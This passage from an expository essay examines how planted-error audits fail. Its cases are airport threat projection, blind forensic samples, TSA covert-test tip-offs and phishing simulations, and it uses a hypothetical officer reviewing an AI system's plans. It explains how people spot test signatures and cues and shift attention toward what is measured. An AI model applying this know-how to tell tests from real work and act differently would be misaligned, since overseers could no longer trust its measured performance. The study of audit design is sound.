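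An s of 50% would require some other signature, such as a tint that all projected bombs share. The two studies contain no evidence of one, but they would probably have missed it. The path model compares planted images that have more of an artefact with those that have less, so it can't measure the effect of a feature that every planted threat has to the same degree. The 9% estimate therefore covers misalignment and little else.

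The formula also assumes that, without their signatures, the recognised threats would have been as hard to find as the rest. This is doubtful, because artefacts are most common in trays and simple bags. Suppose s is 50%, but screeners would have found 95% of the recognised threats by searching anyway. Searching alone would then find 95% of the recognised half and 76% of the other half, or about 86% overall, so the formula makes signatures look more harmful than they are. But if real threats are in more complex bags than planted ones, screeners will miss more of them than any value of h calculated from planted threats would suggest.

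### Blind samples in a forensic laboratory

Airports have to guess at s because nobody asks screeners, when they respond, whether they think a threat is planted. A crime laboratory in Texas, the Houston Forensic Science Center, does ask its staff something similar. In September 2015, it announced that it had begun to slip test samples into the work of the section that measures alcohol and drugs in blood (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). These blind samples arrive in the same way as evidence from the police. Like the screeners, the staff know that the programme exists but not whether they are working on a real case or a test.

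*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme's first three years. The laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the sections it tests, invented the cases, including the suspects' names and addresses. By 2018 it was aiming for blind samples to make up 5% of each section's completed casework, not far above the usual rate for TIP. The analysts completed 901 blind cases by the end of that year and recognised 51 of them as tests, or just under 6%. The 901 include 40 firearms checks that the examiners knew about in advance, but leaving these out hardly changes the overall rate. The rate varied widely between sections.

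| Section | Blind cases completed | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprints, comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprints, processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The analysts' reasons cover every kind of signature. Some noticed flaws of manufacture, such as handwriting on a form that was too neat for a police officer, a fired bullet or cartridge case that looked "too clean", and pure drugs from a supplier that did not resemble Houston street drugs. One analyst noticed unlikely placement on a crowbar, which had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. Others noticed repetition. A firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection, and two drug analysts who worked near each other saw that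 their samples had almost identical chemical spectra.

Analysts made these discoveries by being observant, and the laboratory encouraged them to report their suspicions. It gave a gift card to anyone who correctly identified a blind sample and charged $1 for a wrong guess, and the analyst had to explain the suspicion. Without such an offer, people might keep a useful clue to themselves. But a wrong guess cost only $1, so analysts had little to lose by guessing. One examiner correctly decided that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. Some of the 51 identifications may have been luck, while other analysts may have had suspicions they did not report. Measuring how well analysts can tell blind samples from real cases would also require counting the real cases they wrongly called tests.

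Even so, the laboratory has an estimate of s and can exclude the recognised cases when it judges its analysts' work. Doing so would change nothing here, because Hundl and colleagues rated all 901 results as satisfactory, and if H is 100%, h is also 100%, whatever s is.

That perfect record is less informative than it sounds because an inconclusive answer can count as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases in which examiners had to decide whether the same gun had fired two bullets or cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one, but they gave an inconclusive answer in 40% of the comparisons that had a correct answer. The laboratory had deliberately chosen difficult items, including bullets from guns known to leave poor marks, and Neuman and colleagues warn that the rate may not represent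 real casework. TIP at the European airport erred in the opposite direction by putting so many threats in trays.

The 6% is also no guide to how many planted bombs screeners recognise. Houston's analysts completed about 900 blind cases in more than three years, while a single screener at Buser and colleagues' airport sees almost 700 labelled planted threats in one year, and so has far more opportunity to learn a signature. But analysts can study a case's packaging and paperwork at leisure, which is how they discovered several of the blind cases.

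### Renewing and inspecting planted items

An organisation can reduce repetition by replacing its planted items. If an airport replaced its whole library every year, the average screener in the example above would see a given image less than once before it was removed. Replacement helps less against flaws in how the items are made. New images from the same software will have the same odd angles, and if all the old bombs had the wrong tint, the new ones will probably have it too.

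Houston dealt with this by starting to use drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. These looked like real evidence because they had been, and the examiners were not familiar with the guns. Staff in the quality division also wrote more untidily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and studied how the police package evidence. Supervisors stopped giving similar drug samples to analysts who sat next to each other. Similarly, the officer's staff could collect mistakes that the AI system made in earlier plans and plant them, unaltered, in new drafts. The planted errors would then match the system's writing and the kinds of mistakes it makes.

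Another response is to inspect images before using them. Both studies of TIP artefacts recommend doing this with combined images, in which someone merges a picture of a bomb with a stored picture of a bag and checks the result before it enters the library. This could remove most of the flaws that the raters noticed. But like other stored images of whole bags, combined images are unsuitable for cabin checkpoints. Inspectors may also overlook flaws that a screener with years of labelled examples would notice.

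For cabin baggage, Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest having the software choose more complex bags more often. Only 6% of images of at least medium complexity had an artefact, compared with 24% of all TIP images. The change would reduce artefacts and also make the threats harder to find, addressing both the signature and the larger distortion from easy images. The researchers advise against leaving out simple images altogether, because if the software never put a threat in a tray, screeners would have less reason to look at trays carefully and could miss a real threat.

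None of these measures shows whether a signature remains. Houston's invitation to guess is a way to find out, and an airport could copy it by letting screeners mark a threat as "probably planted" before the message appears. It might want to do so only occasionally, because having to guess whether each bomb is planted gives screeners a new reason to study the differences. Hundl and colleagues say the gift cards made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

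Realistic planted items also take effort to arrange. The laboratory relies on close cooperation with the police, whose officers let it use their names in the invented cases, and on case managers, who stand between the police and the analysts and so conceal where a sample came from. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article about the programme, smaller laboratories without a quality division probably could not easily copy it. Houston has kept it going, however, and the quality division submitted 350 blind samples in 2024 (Houston Forensic Science Center, *Board of Directors Meeting*, 2026).

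A convincing fake can also deceive people outside the test. The minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) record that the Houston laboratory accidentally uploaded two DNA profiles from blind samples to CODIS, the database American police use to link suspects to crimes. The officer's staff would face the same danger if she approved a plan with a planted water shortage and someone carried it out. The staff need a way to identify every planted error that she cannot use herself. In its firearms tests, the Houston laboratory marks many bullets and cartridge cases with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light.

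## Learning when a test is under way

The officer's staff could remove every signature from the planted errors and still get a misleading score. Suppose they use only mistakes that the AI system really made, in its own format, but plant them only on the two days a month when inspectors from headquarters sit in the next room. The officer can guess from the inspectors' presence that errors are coming, read slowly until the inspectors leave, and then go back to skimming.

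### Test cues and signatures

The inspectors are a test cue. The officer can use a test cue to know when to pay attention but, unlike a signature, it doesn't reveal which plan to report. She still has to find the mistake, so her score can't exceed what she achieves when she tries hard. Her extra care also helps her find any real errors that arrive the same day.

Let q be the share of planted errors that reach her while she knows a test is on, a her hit rate at such times, and b her hit rate the rest of the time. Her hit rate for planted errors is then

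H = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when she is alert and 50% otherwise. Staff plant errors only on the two days a month when inspectors visit, and she is alert on both, so she catches 80% of the planted errors. Real errors arrive evenly over all 20 working days, so she catches 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50%, or 53%, of those. The programme has raised her detection of real errors by three percentage points, far less than the 30-point rise in her score on planted ones.

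Some clues both identify a planted item and reveal that a test is under way. If covert testers use the same bag all day, the screener who sees it on the X-ray belt can recognize the test from the bag. Once that screener mentions it to the others, the whole checkpoint knows that a test is on.

### Two teams running the same tests

The best evidence on test cues comes from American airports, where the TSA had long let local staff run their own covert tests of screeners. When an independent contractor repeated these tests in 2015, screeners did worse. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the TSA concluded that the local tests had probably made screeners look better than they were, partly because airports had trouble keeping the tests secret.

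The TSA then made the comparison routine. Each airport with a security director kept a local team of TSA staff and locally recruited testers. Teams from headquarters also travelled to airports every quarter and repeated some of the same scenarios. About 30 people served on the headquarters teams, all screeners or supervisors with no connection to the airports they tested.

GAO compared the two teams' results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three half-years, checkpoint screeners caught a smaller share of the items carried by headquarters testers than of those carried by the other team, whether the items were in carry-on bags or on the tester's body. These gaps exceeded the TSA's own tolerance, but the difference for checked baggage stayed within it. The government keeps the rates and the tolerance secret, so outsiders can't tell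 how large the checkpoint gaps were.

The comparison can reveal a leak because both teams test the same workforce with the same scenarios. If a and b are the same for both, only q can differ:

local H − headquarters H = (local q − headquarters q) × (a − b)

Suppose a and b are 80% and 50%, as for the officer, and screeners notice 60% of the local tests but only 10% of the headquarters tests. The detection rate will be 68% on the local tests and 53% on the headquarters tests. The 15-point gap reveals the local leak but slightly understates its effect, which is to add 18 points to screeners' ordinary rate of 50%, because the headquarters tests leak too. A gap of zero could mean that neither team's tests leak, that both leak equally, or that screeners do no better when they know about a test.

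The result for checked baggage has more than one possible explanation. A tester usually hands over a checked bag at the ticket counter, so the screeners may never see the tester. Machines that automatically raise an alarm also do much of the screening, which probably leaves less for an alert screener to improve.

GAO also found specific cues that could reveal a test. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them, and testing staff said this was routine. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often knew about a local test because the airport always used the same bag. Screeners passed all three local tests that the auditors watched, but failed many of the 19 headquarters tests. Three tests are far too few to show much by themselves, but the result fits the national pattern.

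### Other explanations for the gap

The two teams' tests differed in other ways. Headquarters testers had more training, so they may have been better at hiding things or at behaving like ordinary passengers. The TSA sent each airport a kit with some of the test materials, such as imitation explosive, but about 80 local teams bought the rest and built their own bombs and bags. TSA officials acknowledged that this could affect how easy an item was to find. Random differences between 80 teams would mostly cancel out in a national average, so the items can explain the gap only if local teams tended to build items that were easier to find.

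Another possible cause is the way GAO calculated the rates. Its local rate included small airports, which headquarters teams rarely visited. If screeners at small airports detect more, perhaps because they have shorter queues, the local rate would be higher even if every test stayed secret. The TSA's method avoided this problem by using only airports that both teams had tested. TSA officials also acknowledged differences between the two teams.

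The checked-baggage result is some evidence against these alternatives. Local teams also built those test bags, and those figures included the small airports, yet the rates stayed close. But either factor could matter more in one setting than the other. Poor hiding may make a bomb obvious to a person reading an X-ray image but make little difference to a machine that measures the properties of explosives.

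Leaks therefore seem likely to explain at least part of the gap, though nobody outside the TSA can say how much. The gap generally narrowed between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018. This may be because airports had become better at keeping their tests secret, or because screeners had learned to recognise the headquarters teams.

### The "test warning" email of 2006

Staff sometimes warn each other about a test, which is a much more direct tip-off than a familiar bag. In April 2006, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, began covert tests of the controls on access to secure areas and aircraft at 14 airports. His testers had reached the third airport, Jacksonville in Florida, when security staff at other airports began to warn each other.

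The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reports that a TSA security director in Minnesota then forwarded the messages to the agency's communications centre under the title "TEST WARNING". On the afternoon of 28 April, the centre sent a version ending "We are getting the word out" to about 388 TSA addresses. The message described two people with a stack of false identity papers who changed the date on a boarding pass and tried to put bombs on aircraft. It added that the woman was white but her identity card showed an Asian woman.

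A senior official, who had not approved the message, began to recall it within 14 minutes. At least 187 people still received it, including four at airports that the inspector general had yet to test. Several senior TSA officials knew about the email, but nobody at the agency told the inspector general's office. The testers therefore had no chance to change their methods or replace the people described before they went on to the remaining 11 airports.

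The TSA denied compromising the tests. It argued that the centre's duty officer had feared that impostors were posing as federal employees, that the tests concerned airports rather than the TSA, and that word of the tests had already spread. Kip Hawley, the agency's head, told a congressional hearing in 2007 that "There's been no tip off, no cheating," according to Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing*. In a written reply the following year, reported by Defense Daily, he said that if anyone had compromised the tests, it was the airport police.

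The inspector general's main reply to the impostor theory was that nobody had acted on it. The centre sent the message to TSA directors and their staff, but not to the FBI, the air marshals or the TSA's own intelligence section. People who believed that strangers were putting bombs on planes would surely have called at least one of these. This is a strong argument against the agency's account, but weaker evidence about the duty officer, who may have misunderstood a confusing message that named the wrong department as the source of the tests.

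The DHS Office of Inspector General showed that the email warning reached airports still awaiting a test, but it did not compare results before and after the email, so it did not establish whether the warning changed them. *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin* (2007), the congressional testimony of the department's first inspector general, reports that people who had seen the results told him they were dismal despite the warning. This is hearsay, but such a result would be informative, because people who fail when warned are unlikely to do better when they aren't. A test that everyone knows about therefore still gives a rough upper limit on ordinary performance.

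### San Francisco and Jackson

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) describes an earlier, more systematic case. From August 2003 to May 2004, staff in the airport's screening control centre followed covert testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, and warned screeners before the testers reached a checkpoint. Managers from the TSA and the private contractor that employed the screeners directed the tracking. The Jerusalem Post's *US airport officials cheated on screening tests* adds that the radio warnings sometimes included how a tester had hidden an item. Managers ordered the practice to stop in May 2004, and a screener reported it in a letter that November.

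Ervin testified that the inspector general had also confirmed tip-offs at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, where TSA employees and managers alerted screeners to covert tests. Since Jackson used federal screeners, the use of private contractors can't fully explain the tip-offs. Managers at either kind of airport may have reasons to want good results.

These cases make it risky to compare airports by their test scores. Ervin cited a news report that screeners missed 75% of test items in Los Angeles and 60% at Chicago O'Hare, but only 20% in San Francisco. He mentioned tip-offs as a possible reason for the difference. San Francisco's screeners may also have been better, or their tests easier. Comparing the results of two teams that tested the same airport provides better evidence, because the screeners, equipment and passengers are largely the same.

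### Colleagues who warn each other about phishing

Many employers plant simulated phishing messages in their staff's email, imitating the ones criminals use to steal passwords, and record who clicks on the link. Word of these tests spreads particularly easily because many people receive one at about the same time and can warn their colleagues.

Training feedback given to one employee can alert a whole office to a test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated emails that 19,341 employees received in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020, or more than 11,000 emails per campaign. Employees clicked on 12.47% of them, and each click immediately opened a training page. In an average campaign, about 1,400 people would therefore have learned that a test was under way and could have told others.

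Whether people pass on such warnings is less clear. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers sent employees three simulated emails over six weeks. Click rates fell slightly from one sending period to the next, which could reflect warnings or the training that participants received. The researchers could not rule out warnings but considered a large effect unlikely, because earlier studies had found it to be limited and because the participants were a random sample of less than 10% of the workforce, so few would have had a colleague in the study. When asked in interviews, no participant reported discussing the exercises.

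This is only weak evidence about ordinary campaigns, because a sample of less than 10% leaves most participants with nobody nearby to warn them, while in a campaign that covers a whole office everyone has several colleagues who could. Neither study measured how many people had received a warning. An employer could estimate the effect of warnings by sending the same email to a tenth of the staff in some randomly chosen offices and to everyone in others. If warnings matter, people in the fully covered offices should click less often, especially some time after the first emails arrive.

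### When a warning is a success

When a warning makes everyone careful, the test can no longer measure individuals. But if a clerk notices a suspicious email and warns her colleagues, and none of them clicks on it, the organisation has defended itself well. An employer that treats such a warning as cheating might teach people to keep quiet about real attacks.

It matters whether a real threat would have prompted the same warning. The clerk who noticed the sender's strange address would presumably notice it in a real phishing email too. But someone who warns colleagues only after seeing the training page would not get that cue in a real attack. The San Francisco warnings also depended on the test, because the control room was following known testers and would have had no advance notice of a real bomber.

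The 2006 email contained both kinds of warning. It described the testers, which could help airport staff catch only those testers, but it also advised looking for altered dates on boarding passes, which could help them catch anyone who forged one. If staff had kept checking dates carefully for months, the leak might have improved security even though it spoiled the audit.

An employer can measure both kinds of protection by recording when each person clicks and when someone first reports the test email. Clicks before the first report are a better measure of individual judgement, and later clicks are a better measure of how well warnings spread. This works only if employees can warn each other about a suspicious email without knowing that it is a test.

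If the officer reads better whenever inspectors sit next door, her commander could also use that cue by sending inspectors on random days, with or without planted errors. She would then be careful on more days, though her score on the inspected days would still be inflated. But she might stop reacting to the visits once she learned that most of them involved no test.

### Keeping the time of a test secret

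The TSA's Inspection office, which runs its own national tests, has tried to prevent leaks by giving people little time to pass on a warning. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) reports that the office typically told airport police about half an hour before a test and the local security director five minutes before, with instructions not to tell the screeners. The office could not keep the test entirely secret because police might mistake a tester for a terrorist and hurt someone. The inspector general continued to notify security directors in advance, partly as a courtesy.

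By the time of the 2019 study, Inspection had added further precautions. GAO watched Inspection test two checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round. Inspection's managers explained that once the screeners at one checkpoint know about a test, there is no reliable way to keep the news from the others. Testers also had to wait before returning to an airport, because some had visited the same airports so often that screeners might recognise them. They also had detailed stories ready about the purpose of their trip.

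With these precautions, each test takes more resources. The visit the auditors watched included only four tests, two scenarios at each of two checkpoints. In 2016, Inspection ran one of its scenarios 280 times at larger airports. If those tests were independent and screeners caught about half the items, the national detection rate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Local managers can learn almost nothing about a single airport from four tests, which is one reason they might still want to run their own.

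Local teams received less demanding instructions. They had to vary the hour and the day of the month, and they could not recruit testers from the airport they were testing. Even when the timing is unpredictable, though, a familiar coordinator can give the test away by walking into the checkpoint.

The officer's staff have an easier job because a plan doesn't need an unfamiliar person to deliver it. They can put planted errors into ordinary drafts, from the usual sender, at random times throughout the month. They can also check for remaining cues without planting anything. If the officer spends 20 minutes on each plan when inspectors visit and 10 minutes on equally long and complex plans at other times, she has probably learned when to expect a test.

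### What the TSA has changed since 2019

The TSA accepted all nine recommendations in the 2019 study, including one to examine what might be giving the local tests away. In its reply, which GAO (2019) reprints, the department said Inspection had begun to assess the airports' methods that January and was developing a long-term index of test results.

After the review, the TSA concluded that neither the local results nor those from headquarters were reliable enough for national analysis, according to GAO's later update on the recommendations. It had already stopped using headquarters tests to check the local ones in December 2018. GAO does not say in the update how much of the unreliability came from leaks, but the finding is a reason not to treat the headquarters rate as the screeners' true rate.

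In March 2020, the TSA introduced a replacement called Index Testing. Specially trained teams use standardised items at a nationally representative sample of airports, and the agency sets the day and time of the tests in advance. This addresses two of the main weaknesses in the old comparison, the home-made items and the uneven choice of airports. GAO has closed all nine recommendations as implemented, citing the new procedures and the first results but no direct evidence that screeners have stopped noticing the tests. Airports also kept their local testing programmes, so the TSA could compare local and Index results for the same scenarios to see whether a gap remains.

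## Attention moved from the task to the test

Even if the staff keep the timing secret and remove every signature, the officer can still learn which kinds of mistake they plant. Suppose they always plant wrong quantities of fuel or water. After a few months of feedback she knows this, so she checks every quantity carefully and has less time for the dates and roads.

This reviewer searches honestly and well, but mainly for the kinds of error that the audit plants. Unlike a reviewer who relies on a signature, she does find mistakes. She will also catch more of the real wrong quantities, but she will miss more real errors of other kinds. Her criterion may not have changed, since she can demand as much evidence as before while looking for it in different places.

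More realistic planted errors don't solve this problem. Even if the staff plant fuel mistakes exactly like the AI system's own, the reviewer still learns to check the fuel.

### Sixty seconds for two kinds of error

Suppose the officer has 60 seconds per plan and that real errors come in two equally common kinds, wrong quantities and wrong dates. If she spends t seconds looking for one kind, she finds an error of that kind with probability

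P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/20)

Each additional second therefore helps less than the one before. Her staff plant only wrong quantities, so her audit score is the share of wrong quantities she finds.

| Seconds on quantities and dates | Wrong quantities found (audit score) | Wrong dates found | Average for real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 50 and 10 | 92% | 39% | 66% |
| 60 and 0 | 95% | 0% | 48% |

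When the commander moves from 30/30 to 50/10, her score rises by 14 points and her detection of real errors falls by 12. Moving the last ten seconds as well is an even worse trade, because it adds three points to her score and she no longer finds any wrong dates.

The shift does no harm if the planted kind really is the common one. Let w be the share of real errors that are wrong quantities. The best time to spend on quantities is then

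t* = 30 + 10 × ln(w / (1 − w))

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 60 seconds. A reviewer who spends 50 seconds on quantities is dividing her time perfectly if 88% of real errors are wrong quantities. She does better than with an even split whenever the share exceeds 73%. An organisation that plants the most frequent real error may therefore improve the review by narrowing it.

She could also make up for the distortion by spending more time. If the audit leads her to spend 70 seconds on each plan, 50 on quantities and 20 on dates, she finds 92% of the wrong quantities and 63% of the wrong dates, and her average is back at about 78%. This is plausible, since Chen and Howe's participants searched longer in one experiment when they knew about planted targets. A commander who knows only the score can't tell whether she spent more time on each plan or just shifted time from dates to quantities.

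### Why people neglect what nobody measures

Economists have studied the same problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a builder who remodels a home. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but can hardly measure his courtesy or his attention to detail. Their argument for leaving a bonus for punctuality out of his contract rests on five premises:

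1. The builder has a single stock of attention and can divide it between the tasks as he likes. His effort costs him the same wherever he spends it.
2. The owner can measure one task, perhaps imperfectly, but not the other.
3. A bonus would make the builder better off when he scores higher on the measured task.
4. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain point. Without a bonus he will do that much, and he is willing to divide it as the owner asks.
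5. The job is worth nothing to the owner if the unmeasured task gets no attention.

If the owner pays any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder earns extra only for the hours he spends on punctuality. An hour spent on detail takes him just as much effort, so he puts all his effort into punctuality, which makes the job worthless by the fifth premise. With a fixed wage he does less work in total but divides it sensibly between the two. The owner should therefore pay a fixed wage, even though punctuality can be measured well.

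Not all of this applies to the officer. The third premise can hold even if nobody pays her, because she may want the commander to think well of her. The fifth premise is too strong, since a review that misses every wrong date is still useful. She may also care about real errors for their own sake, which would keep her from ignoring dates altogether.

The most doubtful premise is that attention to one task always comes at the expense of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom relax it in an example about teachers, who teach both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they can't. The best bonus rate for basic skills is

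α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly further effort on each task becomes more burdensome, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

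The important term for a planted-error audit is C₁₂. If it is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, and the bonus for the measured task should be smaller. If B₁ is less than B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂, the bonus should be negative, so that it discourages the measured task. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly.

Looking for planted errors can help a reviewer find other errors, or it can take time away from finding them. To check a fuel figure, the officer has to look up the route on a map, where she may notice that a bridge on it no longer exists. Planting wrong fuel figures would then help her find wrong roads. Dates in an annex are unrelated to fuel, so checking them competes with checking fuel figures for her time. The tasks apparently competed in Paavola and Moore's monitoring experiment, since people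 who also had to report a red circle missed more of the common events.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employers keep the same measure but give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. The officer could check quantities and be scored on planted errors, while a colleague checked dates and roads without a score and so had no test to attend to. But the army would need two readers for each plan, and both might miss an error that can be found only by comparing a quantity with a date.

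### Announcing what the audit will plant

Deciding whether to tell reviewers which kinds of error to expect is equivalent to deciding whether to tell pupils what an exam will cover, which Lazear (2006) examines in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Educators fear that pupils will study only what the test covers, while defenders of testing reply that knowing something is better than knowing nothing. Lazear compares the problem to deterring speeding and concludes that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. He recommends that schools announce exactly what the test will require when pupils find learning difficult.

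A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a plan can contain ten kinds of error, and the staff can plant only two of them. Looking for one kind takes the officer effort v. If she doesn't look for a kind that the staff planted, she suffers a loss K, perhaps an awkward conversation with her commander. For the moment, assume that she cares only about the test.

If the staff announce which two kinds of error they plant, she looks for those two whenever v is less than K and ignores the other eight. If they announce nothing, each kind has a two-in-ten chance of being planted, so she looks for all ten if v is less than 0.2 × K and for none if it is more.

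| Effort of looking for one kind | Kinds checked after an announcement | Kinds checked without one |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.2 × K | 2 | 10 |
| Between 0.2 × K and K | 2 | 0 |
| More than K | 0 | 0 |

An announcement therefore narrows the search of a reviewer who finds checking easy, but gets some effort from one who would otherwise give up. A new officer who needs ten minutes to verify one route may do best with a short list. Her experienced colleague, who can verify it at a glance, should hear only that errors of any kind may appear. A short list may also suit an overworked expert, because v includes the value of whatever else she could do with the time.

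The staff probably can't keep the content of the planted errors secret if they also give feedback. If the first four planted errors that the officer hears about are all of one kind, she has good reason to suspect a narrow test, since an even mix of ten kinds would produce such a run only once in a thousand times. She is then in the same position as someone who was told what the test covers. Secrecy therefore works only if the errors are varied, or if the staff withhold the feedback that would make the audit useful for training.

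### Monitoring one part of a job

Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, tested what happens to the rest of a job when an employer checks one part of it. They hired 91 students to identify the value and country of origin of euro coins. Each student took home four boxes with 780 coins in total, worth €114.70, and chose an exact time the next day to return them. The students could make mistakes, come back late or steal coins, but the researchers told them only about checks for mistakes.

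One group received €20 without any check. In the other two groups, the researchers checked one of the four boxes. Students under the weak penalty lost €1 if that box had more than ten mistakes, and students under the strong penalty lost €15 if it had more than two.

| | No monitoring | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
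| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reported working time in minutes | 112 | 113 | 124 |

The weak penalty did not improve the work. Belot and Schröder report 40% fewer mistakes under the strong penalty, although their averages imply a reduction of about a third. Even that is uncertain, because the number of mistakes varied so much between students that the difference between the two averages, 3.3 mistakes, has a standard error of about 3.6. The share of students who made at most two mistakes was also about the same, at 37% without monitoring and 35% under the strong penalty.

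The evidence on lateness is better. Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return late than those in the unmonitored group. Belot and Schröder doubt that this happened because attention moved away from the unmeasured part of the job. If students were late because they were taking more care over the coins, lateness should have risen only where care did. Students under the weak penalty made as many mistakes and reported as much working time as unmonitored students, but they still returned late more often. The researchers think that students resented the distrust and retaliated by being late because theft would have troubled their consciences more and sloppy work could have cost them money.

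The right response depends on the cause. If the officer neglects dates because her staff plant errors only in quantities, they can start planting wrong dates too. If she no longer mentions badly worded orders because she resents the audit, planting more kinds of error won't help, and the commander would do better to explain what the audit is for.

The researchers checked only one box in four, but the students couldn't know which one, so they had no reason to neglect the other three. Planted-error audits often lack this uncertainty. Checking a random part of the work gives people less reason to neglect the rest than always checking the same part. But the students were sorting coins, not searching someone else's work for errors, so the experiment offers only indirect evidence about reviewers.

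### Trick questions in surveys

Survey researchers use something closer to a planted error. To check whether respondents are reading, they insert a question that appears to be about which sports people play. An instruction hidden in the text above it tells respondents to tick "other" and type "I read the instructions", and those who tick a sport instead fail the check.

In 2015, the psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz tested whether such a trap changes how people answer later questions. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) describes the two experiments. In one, everyone answered a trick question and a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? (Many people say 100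 minutes, but the answer is five.) People who saw the trick question first did better on the puzzles than people who saw it afterwards. In the other experiment, a trick question improved people's reasoning about probabilities.

*Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* (Kung, Kwok and Brown, 2018) reports that the effect did not depend on whether people had seen such checks before. Reviewers may meet planted errors for years, and this result suggests that familiarity alone need not remove the effect. However, the experiments measured only what people did within one session.

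Later studies found that the extra care did not extend far. Hauser and colleagues asked online workers ordinary survey questions before or after a trick question, and analysed the answers of the 1,116 people who passed it. They looked for signs of low effort, such as choosing the first acceptable answer or giving many items the same rating, and at how much the wording and scales influenced answers. Respondents who had not yet seen the trick question gave the same rating to about nine of 13 reality television shows, and seeing it first made no detectable difference.

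The trick question changed one of the 12 effects the researchers examined, a judgement of how important television was in people's leisure time. Twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. The samples were large enough to give at least an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so the researchers would probably have noticed a fairly modest change.

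Kung and colleagues found a similar result with 816 people in two studies. Participants rated statements about their behaviour at work, such as whether they help colleagues who have been absent. Only some of them received an attention check. The checks did not detectably change their average answers or the way they understood the statements.

Neither follow-up repeated the reasoning puzzles, so these results limit the 2015 finding without contradicting it. Hauser and colleagues suggest that a trap may help only with tasks that already look tricky. Similarly, the officer might take more care with totals that look like a puzzle but read the routine paragraphs as before. That would be a narrow gain rather than a shift of attention. To show a shift, an experiment would have to find that people became worse at something else, which these studies did not find.

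### Confusing real threats with tests

A reviewer who thinks mostly about the test may also misunderstand what she has found. Under TIP, a screener who thinks of the task as finding projected threats may take the message "nothing projected" to mean that the bag is safe, although staff are then supposed to inspect it. A real threat is more likely after that message than before it. Suppose a screener stops 10,000 bags, of which 6,000 contain a projected threat, 3,999 contain something harmless and one contains a real bomb. Before the message, the chance that a stopped bag holds the bomb is one in 10,000. Once a projection is ruled out, it is one in 4,000. The mistake is tempting because that chance is still small, and a screener who makes it will almost always be clearing a harmless bag.

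This confusion is dangerous because it can affect any real threat that a screener notices in a bag without a projection, and nearly all the real threats they notice are in such bags. Failing to recheck a bag after finding a projected threat is much less harmful. If software projects threats into 2.9% of bags and screeners find 88% of these, only about 2.6% of bags need a second look.

The rules for what follows each message protect against both mistakes, at least if staff obey them, but they don't show how often screeners make either one. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure this with their TIP data, which record only hits and misses on projected threats. They also found that TIP scores predicted success in covert tests, which suggests that the confusion is not universal. If every screener released a bag after reading that nothing had been projected, skill at finding projected threats would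 hardly help anyone catch an auditor's gun. Measuring the mistakes directly would require covert tests that record whether the screener pressed the button and what happened to the bag afterwards.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and take a real threat for a test. In the earlier example with errors in 3% of plans, 2,900 of every 3,000 errors were planted, so an officer who assumed that any error she found was planted would be right 29 times out of 30. An airport screener who assumed the same would almost never be wrong. Under TIP the assumption does little damage, because the screener presses the same button either way and the message then corrects the mistake. It matters more where nobody corrects it quickly. For example, the officer might return a plan with a fatal water shortage, assume that her staff wrote it as a test, and not think to warn the unit that received a similar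 plan yesterday.

The centre that sent the "test warning" email in 2006 did not alert the FBI, which is some evidence of how people behave once they believe something is a test. If the staff believed that the attempts to get bombs onto aircraft were a test, they were right, so the case doesn't show that anyone mistook a real attack for one. But it suggests that little might happen if someone mistook real attackers for testers. Houston's crime laboratory could measure this confusion more directly by counting its $1 charges for wrong guesses, which would show how often analysts call a real case a test, though not how often they think so without saying it.

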